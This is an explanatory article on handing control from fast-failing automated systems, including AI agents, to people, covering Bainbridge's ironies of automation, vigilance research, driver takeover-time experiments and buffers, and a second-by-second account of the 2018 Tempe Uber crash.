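# Fast-failing AI and automated systems: handing control to a person on very short notice

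## Why sudden failures are hard to hand to a person

Automated systems drive cars, fly aircraft, run power stations and trade shares, and many still depend on a person to step in when something goes wrong. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps, such as by running commands or sending messages, now depend on people in much the same way. A handover is the transfer of control from the automated system to the person. It starts with the first warning and ends when the person controls the situation.

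Handovers are easiest when there is plenty of time. They are much harder in a fast failure, which goes from its first detectable sign to serious or irreversible harm in seconds or a few minutes. Such failures can follow long stretches of good performance, and a person who has had nothing to do for months is unlikely to be ready. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem since the 1940s, when British radar operators kept missing submarines.

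### Announced and silent failures, gradual and abrupt ones

In some failures, the system detects the problem and issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to take control. In a silent failure, the system does neither, so the person must notice the problem unaided. Safety engineers make a similar distinction between faults. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines a "detected fault" as one that a safety mechanism detects within a prescribed time, and a "latent fault" as one that neither the mechanism nor the driver detects. The comparison is loose because a latent fault typically does harm only in combination with another fault.

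*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists both gradual and sudden failures among the risks of AI systems. A model's performance can degrade over time, or a technical problem such as a power cut can stop the system altogether. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that gradual failures can be harder on the person. A sudden break is fairly easy to identify, but an automatic controller can hide a slow failure by correcting for it. Suppose a controller keeps a leaking tank at a fixed level by opening the inlet valve a little wider each minute. The level on the operator's screen stays steady until the valve can open no further, and then it drops. To the operator this is an abrupt failure, although an instrument on the valve would have shown the trend much earlier. Bainbridge concluded that the automation should also monitor for unusual movements of this sort,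 and that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

### The handover as a timeline

A handover under time pressure follows the same steps in nearly every field. A first sign of failure appears, and the system detects it and issues a warning. The person turns their attention to the warning, works out what is happening, decides what to do and acts. The action may then take time to have an effect, because brakes, valves and aircraft do not respond instantly.

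These steps fall into three stretches of time. The detection delay runs from the first sign to the warning. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input, so it covers attention, understanding and decision. The last stretch is the time that the action needs to work. The handover succeeds only if

detection delay + takeover time + time for the action to work < time from first sign to irreversible harm.

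Researchers often measure from the takeover request instead. The time budget is the time from the request until the system can no longer cope or harm occurs, and the takeover buffer is the time budget minus the takeover time. If the budget ends when harm occurs, the condition above means that the buffer must be longer than the time the action takes to work. In a silent failure there is no request, so the detection delay lasts until the person happens to notice the failure.

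Nuclear engineers use nearly the same calculation. For fires at power plants, Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides the available time into the time until the operator receives a cue, the time to diagnose the problem and plan a response, and the time to carry it out. The available time ends when the action would no longer help. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls for timed demonstrations in which operators perform the actions as far as possible. It also calls for enough time to finish the actions before the fire has its consequences.

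Car engineers have a counterpart to the right-hand side of the condition, called the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. The start of the interval is easy to record, but according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), current practice relies on subjective judgement to fix when the hazardous event begins, so the condition is less exact than it looks. The left-hand side is uncertain too, because people differ, and a design that only just works for the average takeover time will fail for many people who are slower than average.

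### A worked example

Suppose that an automatic valve fills a solvent tank and jams open. The flow meter shows too much flow at once, and the tank will overflow 20 seconds later. The alarm, however, depends on the liquid level, which takes 12 seconds to reach the alarm mark. The operator needs 6 seconds to look up, understand and press the button for a backup valve, and the backup valve needs 5 seconds to close. (All of these numbers are invented.)

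| Case | Detection delay | Takeover time | Time for the action to work | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 12 s | 6 s | 5 s | 23 s | Overflow |
| Faster person | 12 s | 4 s | 5 s | 21 s | Overflow |
| Faster alarm | 4 s | 6 s | 5 s | 15 s | 5 s to spare |

Training that cuts the operator's response time by a third would not save the tank, because the late alarm leaves less than 3 seconds to respond. An alarm that uses the flow meter and sounds after 4 seconds would save the tank even if the operator took 9 or 10 seconds to respond.

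Saving a second helps equally whether the alarm sounds sooner or the person reacts faster. In this case, speeding up the alarm saves more time because more of the wasted time came from the alarm, and because engineers can often shorten a machine's delay further than training can shorten a person's. However, an alarm that fires on earlier and weaker evidence will also produce more false alarms.

The operator may not be needed in this chain. If the flow meter can set off an alarm, it can also close the backup valve, which cuts the total to 9 seconds. Closing the valve automatically would be a safe fallback, meaning something the system does by itself if nobody takes over. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer wherever stopping is simple and cheap. But an aircraft in flight can't just stop, and neither can many industrial processes.

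### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her paper dealt mainly with process plants, with some flight-deck examples. She observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails, and Bainbridge's central argument is that months of monitoring prepare the operator poorly for it.

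One difficulty is that manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and undershoots. A formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now perform like a beginner. They may also have trouble interpreting the plant's response, since a strange reading could come from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. When they take over, the process is probably behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual to control.

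Knowledge of the current situation fades as well. Operators in manual control keep a mental picture of the process, made up more of predictions and earlier decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this and must decide with minimal information.

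A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer uses more factors and works faster than a person can, no person can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

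What should designers do instead? Bainbridge's answer depended on speed:

- If the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable.
- If there is less time, heavily practised responses can buy some, but this takes frequent training on a realistic simulator and a good understanding of the possible failures.
- If the failure takes only a few seconds and comes without prior warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. Where that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, the process should not be built.

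The paper's argument is based on other people's studies and on knowledge of control rooms rather than a new experiment. Some of its details, such as the half hour before a shift, have no citation. Still, its main claims are specific enough to test, and later researchers have tested several of them.

### Out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when they have been watching instead of controlling and so lack a current picture of the situation. That picture is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer most associated with the idea, divides it into perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

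Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how people recover when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that makes or recommends decisions from coded rules), then had the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

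Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency and changes in the feedback people receive. They judged the most likely cause to be the shift from active to passive processing of information. People who watch a program decide can retain much less of what is on the screen than people who have to work with the same information to make decisions themselves. This explanation is tentative, because a link between low awareness and slow decisions does not by itself establish why awareness was low.

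A person taking over from a failed system can lose time at more than one stage. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, separate the difficulty of detecting that a system has failed from the difficulty of understanding its state. A good alarm can solve the detection problem, but it helps much less with understanding, because the person still has to work out the system's state in the short time left after the alarm sounds.

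### The decline of attention on a long watch

Silent failures pose a further problem because people are bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that trained and motivated radar operators missed more and more submarines as their watch went on, and it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev describes the resulting experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move one step around a blank circle every second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in each 20 minutes. They missed more skips after the first half hour, but those who took a 30-minute break recovered fully.

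Shalev calls the drop drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies' book *Workload Transition*, puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes of watch, with a slower decline after that. The chapter also reports that in many later studies at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes. People who still detect signals also get slower at it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) cites work in which response times grew over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption.

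Telling people to concentrate has not reliably improved their performance. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but this had no effect. A telephone call halfway through a two-hour session raised performance sharply. Shalev attributes this to the encouraging message, while Klein and Feltmate treat the call as a salient interruption and say that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The experiment as they describe it does not show which explanation is right.

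Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Watchers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background; they may start to demand more evidence before they report anything; or they may stop attending for a while. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies most consistently support the last two explanations. If so, a sharper display will not help much when the watcher's mind is elsewhere, but a sound might.

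It is unclear how far these experiments apply to real automated systems. Mackworth's participants had a signal to find every couple of minutes on average, whereas a mature system might go years between serious failures. Since people detect rarer signals less reliably, the laboratory figures may well overestimate how often someone watching a dependable machine would notice a failure. On the other hand, detection declines much less over time for loud, long-lasting signals than for faint ones, and some experiments with complex displays found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed plenty of signals throughout. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm with a sound has to monitor for unlikely faults, but then asked who would notice when the alarm was not working.

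### Approving, watching and being on call

People often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several sources, including aviation, where the human's job is to prevent unintended harm, and autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions. A fast failure places different demands on the person in each role.

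An approver must agree to each action before it happens. With an AI agent, the request is called an approval prompt. The approver is under no time pressure as long as waiting is harmless, because the harmful action has not started. The weak point is what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

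A watcher lets the system act and interrupts if something looks wrong. The watcher can in principle catch a silent failure while it unfolds, but how quickly they do so depends on human attention, which has the limits that Mackworth found. The system may also act too fast to follow. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that the same user is often trying to do their own work, approve actions and oversee the agent at once.

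A person on call does other things until the system alerts them. This arrangement is realistic about human attention because it doesn't require the person to keep watch, but it gives no protection if the system fails without sending an alert. When an alert does come, the person may have to work out what is happening from scratch. Drivers are in this position in cars that let them look away from the road, and researchers have used driving simulators to measure how long drivers need to take back control.

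## How long drivers take to regain control: the experiments

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. They usually concern conditionally automated cars, which are Level 3 on the scale from the standards body SAE International. In these cars, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. In a Level 2 car, the system also steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to step in without a request.

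### A standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a mock-up of a car while software drives it along a simulated motorway. The volunteer does a non-driving task, called a secondary task, such as reading or playing a memory game. Then an obstacle appears in the lane, the car issues a takeover request, and the volunteer has to brake or change lanes. Researchers record when the volunteer looks away from the task, touches the wheel and first deliberately steers or brakes. Many count an input as deliberate only if it turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moves the brake pedal past 10 percent, which filters out small corrections.

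Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) chose these thresholds in *“Take Over!”*, and many later experiments adopted them. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator at 120 km/h, told them that the automation was flawless, and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in the driver's lane, just as a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same road manually, with no warning except the sight of the crash.

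| Mean result | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

(Acceleration here includes braking and swerving, so a high value means a violent manoeuvre.)

Drivers given less time to take over acted sooner, but Gold and colleagues judged their reactions worse. Three of these drivers made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers didn't look over their shoulder before changing lanes, which did no harm because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty.

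The difference in peak acceleration between the two time budgets was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups of only 15 and 13 drivers. The contrast with manual drivers was clearer, although those groups were even smaller. Even with 7 seconds, drivers taking over from automation manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers with only 5 seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, lists mean takeover times of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds for this experiment. Subtracting these from the budgets leaves average takeover buffers of 2.9 and 4.1 seconds. On average, drivers who got two extra seconds took about 0.8 seconds longer to act and had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

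### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, either while they monitored the system or while they read a newspaper. The drivers took much longer than those in earlier, urgent experiments, and reading the newspaper made their times longer and more variable. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, give the range of these times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. According to Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, the median driver takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on the secondary task.

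*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis of such experiments, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies yielded 520 takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each time is the average for a group of people in one experimental condition, not a single takeover as later papers sometimes say, so individual drivers must have varied even more.

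The extremes come from very different tasks. In one experiment near the bottom of the range, people only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. At the top, people had a 60-second countdown and took control about 20 seconds into it. People also take longer when they have more time within the narrower range that most experiments use. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds went with mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds.

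Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to intervene quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors, puts down the book and adjusts the seat before touching the controls. Takeover time may therefore be long because the driver is careful, or short because the driver is panicking. Since it depends partly on the time budget, a designer can't measure it under one budget and assume it will be the same under another.

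### What the driver is doing, and how the car warns them

Many of the experiments compared two conditions that differed in one respect, such as with and without a handheld device. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more studies |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more studies |
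| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s | Six or more studies |
| Takeover that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more studies |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more studies |
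| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Handheld devices slow takeover largely because drivers have to move their arms from the task to the driving position. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all where takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Purely mental work, such as a memory task, had no clear effect on takeover time. Age had no consistent effect either, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions with more caution.

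Drivers may miss a visual signal if they are looking elsewhere, but a sound or a vibrating seat reaches them wherever they look. Refining a signal that already includes sound or vibration seems to make little difference. Signals that also indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, although they may still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

Drivers take longer to regain control in heavy traffic because they have to look for a gap before they steer. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no secondary task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Dense traffic is difficult to design for because the driver starts the manoeuvre later and the manoeuvre is harder.

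### How much buffer drivers need

A driver who takes over within the time budget still has to deal with the hazard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing further to avoid a collision. These drivers still had a takeover time under the usual definition.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied the takeover buffer in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. At Delft University of Technology, 57 people each drove nine simulator scenarios that combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and always issued its takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit an obstacle. Drivers then had to change lanes, pass the obstacle and return. The researchers recorded braking, steering and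 the shortest time to collision (the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's closing speed). They also asked drivers how satisfied they were, how worried they had been and how much more or less time they would have liked.

Nobody crashed, but drivers given the same 7 seconds did much worse in heavy traffic. They braked harder, came closer to a collision, felt more at risk and thought they had less time. The harder memory tasks also reduced the shortest time to collision and made drivers feel more at risk, but did not significantly change how hard they braked.

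Buffers of 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results overall. Satisfaction peaked there and perceived risk fell almost to zero. Some measures levelled off earlier, and neither steering nor the shortest time to collision differed significantly between buffers of 4, 5 and 6 seconds. The 5-to-6-second result roughly agrees with the review by Liang and colleagues, who subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that about ten earlier studies had recommended. That left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of a good time budget comes after the driver has touched the controls.

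Every budget in the Delft experiment was 7 seconds, which makes its figure hard to interpret. Drivers could have a buffer of 5 or 6 seconds only by taking over within 1 or 2. Those with long buffers were therefore the fast drivers, or drivers in easier scenarios, and they might have performed well with any buffer. To find out whether the buffer itself helped, researchers would have to vary the budget as well. The 7-second budget also made it impossible to test whether a buffer of 8 or 10 seconds would be better still. The drivers generally wanted a longer buffer than they got.

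### Can a time budget be too long?

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome of a takeover follows an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, reaching a peak, and then slowly declining. It declines partly because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm, and a driver with time to spare may go back to the secondary task. In a study of two-stage requests, drivers liked an interval of 7 seconds between the stages, but at 9 seconds they paid more attention to the secondary task. Very early requests also make the automation less useful, because drivers have to take over for problems that the car might have resolved.

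The inverted U is so far a sketch that Liang and colleagues drew from many dissimilar studies, and they call for experiments to measure it. Some results instead favor longer budgets. Older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (2022) compared requests made 18 and 9 seconds before a collision and found that the earlier ones led to safer responses. A long budget also seems much less harmful than a short one. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high past the peak while comfort and efficiency decline.

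Speed complicates any fixed number. Another study in the review found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80.

### Why designing for the average driver fails

An invented example shows how much the average can hide. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of slow responses, as real takeover times do. Let the median be 2.4 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. The mean is then

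2.4 × exp(0.5² / 2) = 2.72 seconds,

the same as the average that Zhang and colleagues found. The assumption is illustrative, since their average came from many groups in different conditions and no single population of drivers need follow this curve.

The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(*t* / 2.4) / 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point). For *t* = 7, the expression inside Φ is 2.14, so 1.6 percent of drivers take longer than 7 seconds. With a 7-second budget, drivers who take longer than 2 seconds have a buffer of less than 5 seconds. Most drivers are in this group, because 2 seconds is below the median of 2.4 seconds.

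| Time budget | Drivers who respond too late | Drivers with a buffer under 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 7% | 100% |
| 7 s | 1.6% | 64% |
| 7.72 s (mean plus 5 s) | 1.0% | 40% |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 7% |
| 12.7 s | less than 0.1% | 1% |

With a 7-second budget and an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, 98.4 percent of drivers respond in time, but nearly two thirds have less than 5 seconds left after taking over, the margin that went with the best performance in Delft. Setting the budget at the average takeover time plus 5 seconds still leaves 40 percent of drivers short of that margin, because the distribution has a long slow tail and its mean lies above the median but well below the slow drivers' times. A 10-second budget, which Mercedes-Benz allows, reduces the share who fall short to 7 percent.

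Two groups of drivers with the same average response time can also differ almost threefold in how often they respond too late. If the mean stays at 2.72 seconds but the standard deviation of the logarithm rises to 0.7, the share of drivers who respond too late under a 7-second budget rises from 1.6 to about 4.5 percent. This is why the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which announced Eriksson and Stanton's results, urged designers to look at the range of times as well as the average.

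Zhang and colleagues found that groups with higher average takeover times also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. The average therefore helps estimate how long the slowest drivers take. But the researchers warn that an accident may come from a takeover time far above the average, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't establish which time budget is safe.

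### Budgets that adapt to the driver

If drivers differ this much, the car could give each of them a different amount of time. Such an adaptive time budget has the form

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The car would estimate the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and where they are looking, and issue its request early enough to leave the buffer. The Delft researchers derived a rule for the buffer from how much extra time their drivers had asked for. The car adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver who needs 2 seconds would get 8.35 in total, and one who needs 5 seconds would get 10.3. Oddly, a driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less in total than one predicted to need 3.

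This rule came closer than the fixed 7 seconds to the budgets that drivers preferred, with an average error 13 percent smaller. The result is modest support for adapting the budget. Most drivers had wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably have come closer too, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting. None of the participants drove with an adaptive budget.

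Predicting how long a driver will need to regain control is also difficult. Steering and pedal sensors can detect whether a driver is physically ready, and cameras can track their gaze, but cameras can fail in bad light or when a hand is in front of the face. Estimates of mental state from heart rate and similar signals are even less reliable. Underestimating the time needed is most harmful for slow drivers, whom the method is supposed to protect.

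The method also requires the car to detect the problem early. At 120 km/h, a budget of 10 seconds means detecting the obstacle 333 metres ahead. Liang and colleagues say that their framework is mainly for situations that are not time-critical, because there is no time to allocate when a vehicle suddenly cuts in. In a fast failure, an adaptive budget can at best keep the car from wasting the time available. Zhang and colleagues therefore emphasise longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles more than better takeover requests.

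### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. The figures from simulators could be wrong in either direction. People in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to react, but they also know that they are in an experiment about automated driving and that something is likely to happen, which may make them faster. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, and a driver's second takeover is about one second faster than the first. In the Delft experiment, drivers had to take over nine times in a row, each time 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had taken control, so they were in a very different state from a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year.

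The averages also leave out the drivers in some experiments who never responded. This hardly matters for ordinary comparisons, but for rare failures these drivers may be the most important people in the sample. It seems reasonable to trust the simulator results on what makes drivers faster or slower, and to be much more careful about the exact number of seconds.

Data from real cars are mixed. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers that took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average from the simulators. The two sets of takeovers may differ in urgency and in how much the drivers expected them, so the difference doesn't establish that drivers are quicker on the road.

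Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars were Level 2, so in many cases the driver stepped in without any request. The data therefore contain no takeover time in the usual sense, but they cover what happens after the takeover. The researchers selected 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The situation typically took about 2 seconds to resolve, and in roughly a quarter of cases it had not resolved after 5 seconds.

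These were real drivers in real traffic, and the danger often peaked after they had taken control. That supports the emphasis on the buffer, although the sample is not typical. All the recordings came from cars with openpilot, an add-on driver assistance and recording system. The researchers made some of them in the Tampa area, and community contributors supplied the rest. Every clip contains a takeover, so the clips can't be used to estimate how often drivers should have stepped in but didn't.

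### A hand on the wheel is not control

Many cars remind drivers to hold the wheel so that they are ready to take over. Holding it saves the time needed to reach for it, but Liang and colleagues note that this time changes little between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The time drivers need to understand the situation does vary, and the position of their hands is a poor indicator of it.

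Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how drivers respond to a silent automation failure, using a real Volvo on a track. A safety driver hidden in the back controlled the car to preserve the illusion of automation. The participants had learned that the system had limits and might not handle an object in the lane, and that they had to supervise it. The system then drove faultlessly behind another car for 30 minutes. When the car ahead swerved out of the lane, it revealed an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 3 seconds away, and the automation neither braked nor gave a warning. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

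Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed video of these 76 drivers frame by frame. Thirty had been required to keep their hands on the wheel, with reminders if they let go for more than 5 seconds, and 46 had not. The requirement did not change when drivers reacted, and the two groups crashed at similar rates. Drivers who crashed were later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some hit the object without ever touching the wheel. Drivers hit the inflatable car at least as often as the garbage bag, which a driver might reasonably choose to run over.

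Of the drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They rated their trust after the event, so the experience may have influenced their answers, but the link fits with the late reactions on video. These drivers saw the obstacle but did not realise that they had to act. Reminders to look ahead had kept their eyes on the road, but neither the reminders nor the explicit instructions before the drive had corrected their belief that the car would respond.

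## Failures without a useful warning: the Tempe and Tongling crashes

The obstacles on the Volvo test track were harmless, but similar failures have killed people on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a fifth of a second after it alerted its operator. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car with Level 2 driver assistance, hit a concrete barrier near Tongling in eastern China two to four seconds after its obstacle warning. All three people in the car died. In both cases, the person at the wheel was supposed to supervise the automation and notice trouble without a warning.

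### Tempe, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was travelling at about 71 km/h on a dry, lit road at night, with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

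| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
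| 1.5 s | Reclassifies her as unknown, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; starts a one-second hold on braking | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

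The software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the pedestrian's class changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it tracked them consistently as a pedestrian, which it never did here. For about four seconds, the sensors detected her walking towards the car's lane while the software predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

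Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The hold applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. When the second ended, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

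Removing the hold alone would not have slowed the car much. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 50 and 56 km/h. Under those limits, the braking would have taken more than a second to reach full force. Uber later set a higher limit of 20 m/s³ on how quickly braking could increase, which would have cut the impact speed to about 35 km/h. The software had already used most of the available time before the hold began.

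The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking would probably have done better, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, which avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research got broadly similar results on a closed course with a crash dummy.

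### Could an attentive operator have stopped the car?

The Board estimated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a curve. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site, and even a careful driver might not have seen the pedestrian before then. Streetlights lit the area, and nothing blocked the view.

That estimate is cautious, because full braking could have started somewhat later than the Board allowed. At the deceleration that police calculated for that road, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 71 km/h, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Even partial braking would have given the pedestrian more time to walk clear.

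The estimate is less cautious in its assumption that the operator would respond like someone who is already driving. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have spent part of those 1.9 seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake. Most of the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track had expected the car to act.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same drive, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert at the first radar detection, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, just enough to stop by the Board's estimate. But one takeover in calmer circumstances is weak evidence of how she would have reacted in an emergency, and an alert that early would have been hard to justify because the pedestrian was not yet in the car's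 path.

### Could Uber expect her to stay attentive?

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this.

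Uber banned phone use, and streaming a show is more deliberate than the fading attention Mackworth measured. The Board still called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, although it checked videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction.

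Uber had also made the driver's job harder. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver too, which removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or the driver using a phone.

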